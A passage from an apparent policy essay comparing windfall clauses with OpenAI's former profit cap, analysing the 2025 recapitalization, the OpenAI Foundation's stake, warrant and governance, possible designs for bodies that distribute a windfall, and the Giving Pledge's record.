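When a profit cap takes effect depends on how much investors put in, not on the size of the world economy. If a company had $275 billion of fixed claims, paid out $50 billion a year and raised no more money, its charity would start to receive the excess in the sixth year and would get the full $50 billion annually from the seventh. If the company's annual profits were also $50 billion, it would owe nothing under O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrative windfall clause, because that is less than 0.1% of gross world product (GWP).

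The gap is just as wide at very high profits. If the same company earned $2.56 trillion in its first year and paid all of it out, the charity would receive about $2.3 trillion under the cap, compared with $268 billion under the windfall clause. A fixed cap therefore gives the charity much more, provided that the company distributes its profits and does not need much new capital. AI developers have needed enormous amounts of capital, and each new funding round adds to the claims that must be paid before the charity's. The amount a company has raised does not affect what it owes under a windfall clause.

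A windfall clause and OpenAI's profit cap also bind in different ways. Under a windfall clause, the distributor has only the company's promise, which it may need a court to enforce. OpenAI's cap limited what investors owned, so once an investor had received the maximum, the rest already belonged to the charity. OpenAI had also written a duty to put its mission first into the company's operating agreement. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring plans, explained in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that they could enforce this duty.

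But the parties to an ownership agreement can rewrite it. Microsoft's first $1 billion made up 85% of the partners' contributions, which gave it an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure and over distributions. The charity needed Microsoft's consent to tighten the terms, but it could loosen them and had a reason to, because the board responsible for the charity's claim to the excess also controlled a company that badly needed money. A distributor whose only job was to collect the excess would have had little reason to accept increases of 20% a year in the cap, but OpenAI had no such distributor. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped claims with what its *Our structure* calls "conventional equity".

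## What did OpenAI's charity give up and receive when the cap was removed?

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's charity gave up its right to all profits above the investors' caps. In exchange, it received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a warrant (a right to more shares later if stated conditions are met). The charity also kept the power to appoint the company's directors and renamed itself the OpenAI Foundation. Whether the trade was good for the charity depends mostly on how rich OpenAI becomes, but also on how much OpenAI owed its investors ahead of the charity, a figure the company has never published.

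### From the first plan to the final terms

News broke in September 2024 that Sam Altman planned to take control of OpenAI away from the charity's board, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October. In December, OpenAI announced a plan for the company to become a public benefit corporation (PBC) and run its own business, while the charity would hire staff to work on causes such as health care, education and science. The announcement did not mention the profit caps. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that the plan would have left the charity with no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder.

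In January 2025 the press put the charity's proposed stake at about $30 billion. That was about 9% of the company at the $340 billion valuation OpenAI was then seeking, or about 19% at the $157 billion valuation from its previous funding round.

A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 9 April 2025 to protect the charity's assets. On 5 May, OpenAI changed its plan so that the charity would keep control of the company and become a large shareholder in it, but the company would still remove the caps. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta for the reversal.

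Microsoft had to agree as well, since it could effectively veto changes to OpenAI's structure. By 11 September the two companies had a non-binding memorandum, and OpenAI's chair announced that the charity's stake would exceed $100 billion (Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*). Seven weeks later the stake was set at 26%, or $130 billion. The percentages implied in January would have given the charity between $45 billion and $95 billion at the same valuation, so it gained at least $35 billion from the months of negotiation.

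### Why investors wanted the caps gone

OpenAI wrote to Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that many potential investors had stayed out of recent funding rounds because it could not offer them ordinary shares, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on "near-term structure changes". It added that, among its competitors, Elon Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion, Meta planned to spend as much as $65 billion on AI that year, and Google planned to spend $75 billion.

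OpenAI raised money at rapidly rising valuations while the caps were still in force, but investors may have been paying for the shares they expected to get. If so, those valuations are weak evidence of what they would have paid for capped interests. The company's accounts fit this explanation. The Financial Times, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, explained that investors held "convertible interest rights", which OpenAI had to book as debts and revalue as the company's price rose. Leaked accounts in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* show a loss of $41.55 billion for 2025 from revaluing these rights and a warrant liability. Interests close to their caps could not have gained so much, although interests far below a high cap could have.

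OpenAI partly created this pressure itself. The charity's board controlled the company, which accepted these conditions before anyone had settled what the charity would get for giving up profits above the cap. After that, holding out for a better price would have put at risk both the company's funding and the value of the charity's own claim.

### Who owned what afterwards

| Owner | Claim under the caps | Holding on 28 October 2025 |
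|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charity | About $6 billion, plus everything above all the caps | 26%, about $130 billion, plus the warrant |
| Microsoft | $92 billion, rising by 20% a year from 2025 | About 27%, or $135 billion |
| Employees and other investors | Capped claims, mostly unpublished | 47%, about $235 billion |

None of these shareholdings has a cap on its value. For example, if OpenAI had paid off Microsoft's $92 billion claim after one 20% increase, Microsoft would have received about $110 billion, before any adjustment for inflation. Its shares were instead worth $135 billion on the first day, and it keeps any further gains.

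Microsoft also lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, but OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Transformer reports that Microsoft would still get roughly 20% of OpenAI's revenue until an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has built AGI. According to *Leaked OpenAI financials show $38.5B loss and compute burn*, OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025.

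What the charity gave up is harder to value because its main asset was its claim to returns above the caps. The disagreement is about how much that claim was worth. OpenAI didn't dispute that it was valuable, and in its letter to Bonta, OpenAI described the charity's "capped and residual equity stakes" as the charity's principal charitable assets.

### The warrant

OpenAI has published one sentence on when the Foundation would receive shares under its warrant. The Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price "increases greater than tenfold after 15 years". A tenfold rise over 15 years is growth of about 16.6% a year. The further the price is above a set level when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation gets.

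Not For Private Gain describes the condition as a tenfold rise "over the next 15 years", which a temporary peak could satisfy. OpenAI's explanation refers to the price at expiration, in October 2040. Under OpenAI's description, the Foundation would get nothing if the share price reached twelve times its starting level in 2035 but fell to nine times by 2040.

Whenever OpenAI issues new shares, it also raises the total value the company must reach to meet the trigger, a tenfold rise in the share price. At closing, that rise meant a company worth $5 trillion. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which increased the number of shares by about a sixth. The same rise in the share price now means a company worth about $5.8 trillion.

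OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, but a tax filing valued the Foundation's rights to OpenAI shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). These rights are presumably the warrant, since a Chinese summary of the same report, IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), describes the Foundation's assets as shares and warrants.

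The Black–Scholes formula, the standard method of pricing options, can be used to estimate roughly how much of the company the warrant covers from that value. Suppose the set price is ten times the closing price, the interest rate is 4.5%, and the share price typically moves by 60% in a year. Then a warrant worth $26.8 billion would cover about a tenth of the company. If the price typically moves by only 40% a year, the warrant would cover about a fifth, and at 80% about 7%. The real terms may differ from those of an ordinary option, so a tenth is only a guess, but it's probably closer to the truth than assuming that the warrant is negligible or that it restores most of what the charity lost.

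### When would the cap have paid more?

Let V be the value of the company and C the total of all capped claims that come before the charity. If the company paid out its whole value, the charity would receive

under the cap: V − C, or zero if C is larger than V

with its shares: 0.26 × V

The two are equal when V = C ÷ 0.74. Below that value the charity does better with the shares, and above it the charity would have done better with the cap. If C is $1 trillion, the crossover is at about $1.35 trillion:

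| Value of the company | Charity's amount under the cap | Charity's amount with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The $1 trillion figure is only an assumption. The best public evidence on C is David Schizer's testimony that claims under the 2023 terms totaled $275 billion. If that was still the total in October 2025, when the company was worth $500 billion, the excess was $225 billion, far more than the $130 billion in shares that the charity received. One 20% increase would have raised the claims to $330 billion and cut the excess to $170 billion. Investors who joined after 2023 also had claims, and a single $10 billion investment with a cap of four times would have added $40 billion,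 bringing C to $370 billion. The shares were worth more than the excess at closing only if C was above that level. The charity may therefore have received more or less than an immediate payout would have given it that day.

An immediate payout was never likely, though, and a claim on the excess can be valuable even when the company is currently worth less than C. Suppose C is $1 trillion and investors value the company at $500 billion because they think it has a 5% chance of becoming worth $10 trillion and will otherwise be worth nothing. The charity's claim on the excess is then worth $450 billion on average, compared with $130 billion for the shares. If the company is instead certain to be worth $500 billion, the claim is worth nothing. Anyone who thinks AGI will either make OpenAI extremely rich or never arrive should therefore think the charity sold its claim for too little.

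The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair exchange would have left the charity with more than half of the company, Transformer reports. On his blog, TheZvi, he writes that the charity previously held "the bulk of the profit interests". OpenAI's own statements give him some support. In 2019 it said that if it succeeded, it expected to create many times more value than it would owe its investors and employees.

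However, a fixed C makes the old arrangement look better than it was, because the claims were due to rise by 20% a year. If OpenAI had made no payments and raised no more money, $275 billion in claims would have grown to about $4.2 trillion by the time the warrant expires in 2040. The crossover would then be at $5.7 trillion, close to the value at which the warrant starts to pay. This may be a coincidence, but someone trying to compensate the charity for the lost excess would have put the trigger roughly there.

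The compensation is still partial. Above the trigger, the charity's shares give it 26 cents of each extra dollar of the company's value, and a warrant on a tenth of the company would add 10 cents. Under the cap, the charity would have received the whole dollar. If the company is worth $10 trillion in 2040, the shares and a warrant of that size would give the charity about $3.1 trillion. The old terms would have given it $5.8 trillion if the claims had risen to $4.2 trillion, or $9 trillion if they had stayed at $1 trillion.

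If C is $1 trillion, even a warrant on every share the charity does not already own could not make up the difference. The warrant would give the charity all value above $5 trillion, but at that point the charity would already have $2.7 trillion less than it would have had under the cap.

### Was it a fair price?

OpenAI argues that the company would have been worth much less with the caps, so its case for ordinary shares does not depend on the charity getting the same fraction of the company as before. In its view, investors and employees want shares they can understand and compare with what other companies offer. If OpenAI can't raise enough money, the argument goes, companies with no charitable mission will build AGI first, and the charity's right to returns above the caps will be worth nothing.

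This is persuasive if OpenAI is only moderately successful. Suppose again that C is $1 trillion. If the capped company would have been worth $1.2 trillion, the excess would have been $200 billion, and the charity's 26% stake matches that once the new company is worth just $770 billion. But if the capped company would have been worth $2 trillion, the change has to raise its value to about $3.85 trillion for the charity to break even. If it would have been worth $10 trillion, the company has to reach about $35 trillion, leaving the warrant aside.

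The shares can also produce money sooner, because the charity can sell them whenever it finds a buyer, whereas it might have waited decades for the excess. OpenAI's chair emphasised this on the day of completion, writing that the charity had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" (Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*). Early money is more useful to a charity that expects the next few years to matter most. OpenAI's charity had only about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025.

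But the right to profits above the cap was much better insurance against mass unemployment than 26% of the company, because it would have paid most if AI made OpenAI extraordinarily rich. Investors had agreed to limit their gains in that case, but would now keep most of them.

Not For Private Gain accepts that the shares and warrant could be worth as much as what the charity gave up, but considers this unlikely. The coalition's more basic objection is that outsiders cannot check this, because OpenAI has disclosed neither the caps nor the terms of the warrant. The tax filing has since valued the share rights but not the excess the charity gave up.

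The coalition also worries that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to rush. The Foundation oversees safety decisions, but it will lose a great deal of money if the share price is slightly too low in October 2040, so delaying a dangerous model could be expensive for it. This conflict is real, but the old terms created a similar one. The claims that had to be paid before the charity received anything rose by 20% a year, so each year of delay meant a longer wait for its first dollar. Once those claims were paid, the charity stood to receive everything left over.

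According to OpenAI, the charity's board took advice from independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. Its approval would be stronger evidence of a fair price if the board had negotiated with a separate party. After the exchange, all but one of the charity's directors also sat on the company's board. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, questioned in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the Foundation was really independent of Sam Altman.

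### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general came closest to negotiating on the public's behalf. Under Delaware law, Jennings represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. She and Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalization in return for commitments from OpenAI. The fullest public version of these commitments is a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), dated 27 October 2025, which mostly concerns control of the company.

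The charity holds special Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company needs the charity's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create most kinds of new shares that carry a vote on directors. These rights last as long as the charity keeps the shares, and its board decides whether to give them up.

On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The charity's Safety and Security Committee can stop the company from releasing a model, even one that falls within the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, and a second director had to leave that board within a year.

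OpenAI must also give California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, 21 days' notice before the charity consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a serious reduction in the rights of the Class N shares. The notice gives him time to hire experts at the charity's expense and go to court, but it does not give him a veto. Senior people from the company must be available to meet his office every quarter.

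Two terms concern money. The company must give the charity free access to whatever research, AI models, staff and other support it reasonably needs, and the charity's board settles any disagreement about what that includes. This could be worth a lot, depending on how much the charity asks for. The other term, a condition of California's agreement, is that the exchange is "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the charity. Bonta relied on information from OpenAI and its advisers for this. Jennings hired an independent financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis, but her announcement does not include its analysis.

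Neither the California memorandum nor the Delaware announcement mentions the profit caps or the warrant, puts a value on the excess, or sets a minimum for the charity's stake. The attorneys general protected the charity's supervisory role much more carefully than its financial stake, perhaps because most of the alarm over the December 2024 plan had been about the charity losing control.

Even so, the charity has less control than before. Until 2025, the mission took priority over profit in all the company's decisions. Now it has strict priority only on safety and security, and the directors must otherwise balance it against other interests, including shareholders'. Not For Private Gain criticizes the loss of this priority in decisions such as lobbying. The charity also gave up its right to govern AGI once OpenAI builds it. Microsoft's rights used to exclude AGI, but they now cover any models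 OpenAI develops through 2032.

The other shareholders also have some power over the board, because directors can be removed with two-thirds of the shareholder votes. They cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and if the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes have to be in favour. This protection weakens as the Foundation's percentage falls, so the lack of a minimum stake affects its control as well as its money.

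Despite these objections, Not For Private Gain calls the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan, which would have ended the charity's control and left the attorneys general with little authority over the company.

### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was one of its early donors, sued to remove Altman and reverse the company's conversion. The day after the recapitalization, his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, promised to continue the suit: "The AGs cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025). "Hastily" seems unfair, because Jennings had been reviewing the plans for more than a year. But he was right that the agreement did not settle other people's claims, since the California memorandum states that it has no effect on any other litigation.

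OpenAI replied that Musk wanted to hurt a competitor. He did stand to gain if OpenAI failed, because he owned xAI, but his motives don't affect whether the charity received a fair price.

Musk sued for $150 billion, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). The judge dismissed the case in May 2026, after the jury found that he had sued too late. The recapitalization therefore stands, but the verdict did not settle what the excess was worth. No appeal court appears to have revived the case by early December 2026.

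The attorneys general could still act. Bonta's agreement not to object depends on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI withheld something important about the value of the excess, he could argue that the agreement no longer protects the company.

### What the Foundation holds now

The Foundation's assets at the end of 2025 included $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in share rights. This total of $167 billion made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

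Since then, OpenAI has sold new shares, which reduces the Foundation's percentage but does not by itself make its shares less valuable. Investors in the March 2026 round received about 14% of the company. If the Foundation bought none of those shares, its stake fell from 26% to about 22%, and any new shares for employees would have reduced it a little further.

| Date | Value of the company | Foundation's stake | Value of its shares |
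|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | $500 billion | 26% | $130 billion |
| 31 December 2025 | About $540 billion | 26% | $140 billion |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | About 22% | About $190 billion |
| December 2026, if OpenAI reaches its target | $1.25 trillion | About 22% | About $275 billion |

The last row is far from certain. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors were less interested than it expected. It had not completed the round by 1 December.

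OpenAI filed confidential paperwork in June 2026 to list its shares on a stock market, but warned that the listing "may be a while" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Later that month, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

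Until OpenAI's shares are listed, the Foundation can sell them only in private deals, and the values in the table are estimates based on what investors paid for much smaller stakes. A listing would make selling easier, although selling a fifth of the company quickly would push the price down. The Foundation would keep its right to appoint directors, which comes from the Class N shares. But each ordinary share it sold would reduce its part of any later windfall, and it no longer has a separate claim to profits above the cap.

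## Who would receive the money, and who would decide its use?

Under a windfall clause, the company pays a distributor, which decides how to use the money. O'Keefe and colleagues did not design a distributor in detail, but they proposed four criteria for a good one and sketched three bodies that might meet them. The OpenAI Foundation is a real case to compare with these sketches, because it holds a fortune on behalf of all humanity and has begun to spend it.

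### Four tests

A distributor should be effective, which most simply means doing as much good as possible with each dollar. O'Keefe and colleagues also mention a narrower aim, undoing the harm that AI causes. The money can go to different people depending on the aim. Malaria nets save lives cheaply in places where AI may never have put anyone out of work, while many of the people who lose good wages to AI may live in rich countries.

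A distributor should also be accountable, so that powerful people can't use the money for their own ends. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest controls such as requiring two people to approve each payment and rewarding whistleblowers. They think a legitimate distributor should give everyone some voice, because the clause exists to benefit everyone. People might elect some of its managers or have a right to challenge them in court. Finally, companies have to accept the arrangement, or none will sign. To attract them, the distributor could publicise their generosity or let them influence how it spends the money.

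Letting companies influence how the money is spent conflicts with accountability, because one purpose of the clause is to limit powerful people's control over the windfall.

Effectiveness can conflict with legitimacy, because the most effective spending would probably go almost entirely to the poorest countries, and people elsewhere might object to getting nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the clause could guarantee every country some money, possibly in proportion to its population. But then the money could do much less good. Suppose a dollar does ten times as much good for the poorest tenth of the world's people as for anyone else. A distributor that shares out half its money by population and spends the other half on the poorest tenth would do about 40% less good than one that spends everything on them.

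### Three sketches

| Distributor | Where the money goes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund | From the company to the fund, then to projects that improve people's lives | A group of expert managers |
| Windfall Trust | From the company to a trust, then to everyone alive | Trustees |
| AI for Good Fund | From the company to an oversight body, then to specialised teams called "pods" | The oversight body funds and closes pods, and each pod chooses its own projects |

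The managers of the Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would be experts in fields such as public health and economics, and they would pay only for highly cost-effective programmes. They would come from different countries, and none could approve a grant that mainly benefited their own. They might also vote in secret. This would make bribery harder, because a briber could not check how a manager had voted, but it would also hide who was responsible for a bad decision. Whoever chose the managers would have much of the power over the fund, but O'Keefe and colleagues do not say who that would be.

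In the United States, usually only a state attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore borrow the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne's proposal that a charity's charter should give an outside "contract plaintiff" the right to monitor the managers and sue them. If OpenAI's charity had had a contract plaintiff in 2025, someone other than the attorneys general could have examined the terms on which the charity gave up its claim to profits above the caps.

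The Windfall Trust would make all living people, or perhaps all adults, equal beneficiaries of a single trust. The trustees could pay the money out or invest it for later generations. Any beneficiary could in principle go to court to enforce the trustees' legal duties, but few people would do so over a tiny fraction of the fund. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest protecting the money from seizure by setting up several trusts in different countries and cutting off any that a government captures.

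They also suggest that the trust could buy the company or some of its assets, which would return part of the windfall to shareholders and make the clause more attractive to them. But the trustees would have to bargain hard over the price, since any overpayment would return donated money to the donors.

In the AI for Good Fund, each pod would use AI in one field, such as health or infrastructure, to advance the United Nations' goals for reducing poverty and protecting the environment. National governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives could share the seats on the oversight body, which would give companies a more direct role than in the other two sketches. Companies could also supply the computing and AI systems that pods would need. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a company donate these services and deduct their value from what it owes, but only if a pod asks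 for them. Pods might well ask often if the company had the best AI in the world, and someone would have to decide what the services were worth.

### What $488 billion could do

The illustrative windfall function requires a payment of $488 billion in O'Keefe and colleagues' main example. Divided equally among the 8.3 billion people alive in 2026, that is about $60 each. An extra $60 would raise the income of someone living on $600 a year by 10%, and of someone living on $60,000 by 0.1%. If a given percentage rise in income is worth the same to everyone, as economists often assume, each dollar does a hundred times as much good for the poorer person.

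If the distributor paid only the poorest tenth of the world, each person would get about $590 a year, or $1.60 a day. The World Bank's extreme poverty line is $3 a day at American prices, but $1.60 buys considerably more in a poor country than in the United States. If it instead paid only people who had lost their work to AI, and there were 100 million of them, each would get $4,880 a year.

Dividing the money equally among countries would be much stranger. Each of the United Nations' 193 members would receive $2.5 billion, or less than $2 per person in India and about $250,000 per person in Tuvalu.

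The distributor could also pay for public goods, which many people can use at once without using them up. The US National Institutes of Health, the world's largest public funder of medical research, spends a little under $50 billion a year, and $488 billion is about ten times as much. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would be worth far more than $60 to many families. But research can fail, and somebody has to choose which diseases to study. Equal payments probably do less good, but they leave a committee much less to decide, and people who disagree about what to fund can each spend their own share.

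### The OpenAI Foundation as a distributor

When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation had eight directors, including Sam Altman and the chair, Bret Taylor. OpenAI describes all of them except Altman as independent, but all except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board.

David Vélez and Robin Vince joined the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company in July 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that each runs a business that OpenAI features on its website as a customer. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its board. The Foundation had promised the attorneys general a second director who was not also a director of the company, and Christiano qualifies because he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. If nobody has left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors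 are also directors of the company.

The overlap affects spending as well as safety. If the Foundation wants to sell shares to pay for grants while the company is raising money, the two compete for the same investors. The company would probably prefer the Foundation to wait, and most of the people deciding for the Foundation also have duties to the company.

The Foundation's figures are easier to interpret with its promises kept separate from its payments:

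| Date | What the Foundation did | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Committed money to health research and AI resilience | $25 billion |
| During 2025 | Awarded grants | About $41 million |
| March 2026 | Announced planned spending for the next year | At least $1 billion |
| Eight months to December 2026 | Approved grant commitments | $1 billion |

Taylor used "AI resilience" to mean practical ways of increasing AI's benefits and reducing its risks. He set no deadline for the $25 billion. The figure for 2025 comes from a tax filing described in a New York Times report, which Slashdot quotes. It equals about $1 for every $4,000 of the Foundation's assets at the end of the year, though the Foundation had owned most of them for only two months. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations in the United States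 that December.

Spending has since risen quickly. The OpenAI Foundation planned to give away $1 billion within a year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). It had approved that much by December and already paid out hundreds of millions of dollars, according to IT之家's summary of the New York Times report.

Not For Private Gain still considers this slow. It values the Foundation's stake at roughly $200 billion, so $1 billion is about 0.5% of it. American law requires private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets a year, but the Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so the rule does not apply to it. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion commitment would take at least 25 years to fulfil, yet Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

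The Foundation has a reasonable case for starting slowly. Following the 5% rule would have meant spending more than $8 billion in 2026, but the Foundation hired its first full-time staff only in March and still had no chief executive in September. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* says its head of life sciences, Jacob Trefethen, previously oversaw more than $500 million in grants. That experience is substantial, but $8 billion is about sixteen times the amount he oversaw.

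Recipients may not be ready either. In *A Tsunami of AI Philanthropy Money Is Coming. Are You Ready?*, Vota (2026) calculates that three new pools of AI philanthropy would pay out about $17 billion a year under the 5% rule, and thinks most of the international development sector is not organised to receive the money. A windfall clause could produce a payment almost thirty times as large, which strengthens the case for small early payments.

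### Why a large shareholding may yield little cash

Almost all of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares and rights to them. Shares produce cash only when the company pays dividends or the owner sells or borrows against them. OpenAI is losing money and raising more from investors, so it is unlikely to pay dividends soon. For now, the Foundation can sell only to private buyers.

Even so, the Foundation could raise $25 billion by selling a little over an eighth of its shares, or about 3% of the company, at the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. If it instead sold 5% of its remaining shares every year for ten years, its stake would fall from about 22% to 13%, assuming the company issued no new shares. The smaller stake would still be worth as much as the original if the share price rose by a little over 5% a year.

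The Foundation would keep its right to appoint the company's directors, but selling shares would make it easier for other shareholders to remove them. If the Foundation holds 22% of the votes and opposes a removal, the removal needs about 85% of the remaining votes. If it holds 13%, the removal needs about 77%. The Foundation would still choose the replacements, so the other shareholders could disrupt its control but not gain control themselves. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers will survive a stock market listing.

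There is also an argument for selling shares sooner. A Foundation with fewer shares would lose less money if it delayed a dangerous model, and its grants would depend less on one company's fortunes. But it would also receive less of any later windfall.

### Should a private body decide?

A distributor with $488 billion a year could spend more than twice what all the rich countries together gave in official foreign aid in 2024. Voters can remove a government whose priorities they dislike, but they could remove the distributor's managers only if its rules allowed it. The public has no vote on the OpenAI Foundation's directors. Orson Aguilar, the coalition leader who questioned the foundation's independence, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether it was "a drawer on Sam Altman's desk" rather than a true foundation.

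Charities are among the groups most likely to scrutinise OpenAI, but they may hesitate to criticise the OpenAI Foundation because it is such a large potential donor. OpenAI has also subpoenaed nonprofit critics in litigation over its restructuring. The Foundation does give community groups unrestricted money and lets them use any company's AI products or none, but it still decides which groups get the money.

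The usual reply is that governments would share the money less widely. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them, and tend to do less good per dollar than the best charities. If the US government collected $488 billion in tax and spent it all at home, each American would get about $1,400 and the other 96% of the world's people would get nothing. This seems especially unfair if the company earned its profits worldwide and the people who lost their jobs to AI live in many countries.

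But this is an argument for a distributor that gives globally, which a private body won't necessarily do. Nearly all of the Foundation's grants in 2025 went to American community groups. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced another $50 million for 163 nonprofits, all based in the United States. That $50 million is a small part of the $1 billion, and the Foundation's newer projects on forecasting for smallholder farmers and on voice-based AI could reach many more people in poor countries. Medical research can also benefit people everywhere, regardless of where it is done.

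The Foundation's mission refers to all of humanity, but its agreement with California's attorney general commits it to holding charitable assets in the state "for the benefit of Californians", according to Not For Private Gain's summary.

OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the US government 5% of their shares. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not said whether it would contribute new shares or existing ones, possibly including the Foundation's. If all of OpenAI's 5% came from the Foundation, a charity with a global mission would give nearly a quarter of its holding to one national government.

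An international organisation could distribute the money as a compromise, but its members would be governments with the same preference for their own citizens. The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund's rule against managers approving grants to their own countries would help, although two managers could still agree to support each other's countries. A distributor could avoid much of this bargaining by committing, before it has any money, to a formula such as equal payments to everyone or payments to the poorest first.

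### From a global trust to advice for governments

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, has worked on a more detailed design for a windfall trust, covering its investments, governance and payment formula. In late 2024 it was turning this work into a separate organisation, the Windfall Trust, named after the one O'Keefe and colleagues sketched. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, a summary of a talk by Anna Yelizarova, explains that all of humanity would own the trust's assets, but the poorest people would receive a basic income first, creating an income floor that rises over time.

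A trust with $1,500 to give to four people with annual incomes of $500, $1,000, $2,000 and $10,000 could pay each of them $375, leaving the poorest with $875. It could instead create an income floor by spending $500 to bring the poorest person up to $1,000, then another $1,000 to bring the two poorest up to $1,500. The floor does much more for the poorest person. Unlike equal payments, though, it requires the trust to know what everyone earns, and it weakens the incentive to work, because someone below the floor who earns another $100 receives $100 less from the trust.

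By 2026 the Windfall Trust was describing a different kind of work. IACC's *Adrian Brown*, a profile of its founder and chief executive for an anti-corruption conference, calls the trust a "policy accelerator" that helps governments, institutions and communities prepare for advanced AI's effects on jobs, wealth and tax revenue. Deric Cheng, who writes its newsletter, says its purpose is to guide society through the economic transition to AI. This may be more useful for now, because a global trust without any known signatories would have nothing to distribute, whereas governments already collect taxes and pay benefits.

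Some recent proposals would share AI itself as well as the money it earns. In an essay for the Windfall Trust, Katya Klinova, who leads work on AI for development at the United Nations, calls for a large effort to build AI that meets the needs of lower-income countries, working with the communities that will use it. She considers this a necessary complement to redistributing wealth. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (2025), by Adan, Wiaterek, Yelizarova and colleagues, proposes a system for giving people fair access to AI's opportunities while managing its risks.

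A company can share access to its AI long before it earns a windfall. A farmer who gets a useful weather forecast this year benefits even if AI never makes any company extraordinarily rich. But people given access to a powerful system may misuse it, and the company can later withdraw access or raise its price. Access also doesn't replace lost wages, so a person who has lost their job to AI still needs money for rent.

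## Have comparable promises to give been kept?

No company has yet owed anything under a windfall clause, so the closest evidence comes from people and companies that promised to share smaller fortunes. Some of them bound themselves legally, but most did not.

### The Giving Pledge

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge in 2010. Signers promise to give at least half of their wealth to charity during their lives or when they die. The promise is not legally binding. The Giving Pledge (2026) explains that the organisation does not collect money, hand it out or tell signers which causes to support. It also does not track what they give.

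In *The Giving Pledge at 15*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025) estimated how much the pledge's signers had given. They work at the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank that wants higher taxes on large fortunes. They took signers' wealth from Forbes and estimated their gifts from foundations' tax filings, press reports and donors' own announcements. Of the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in 2010, 32 were still alive and still billionaires in 2025. Their combined wealth had grown by 283%, or 166% after inflation, and they had given away 17.8% of it. Only one couple, Laura and John Arnold, had given half.

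The 283% figure overstates how much a typical signer's wealth grew. Fewer than half of the 32 gained more than 200%, while the wealth of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan rose by more than 4,000%. The figure also leaves out about seven signers who are no longer billionaires largely because they gave so much away. Still, growth of 283% over 15 years is about 9.4% a year, even after subtracting everything the signers gave.

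To work out how much of a living signer's wealth has gone to charity, Collins and colleagues use the formula

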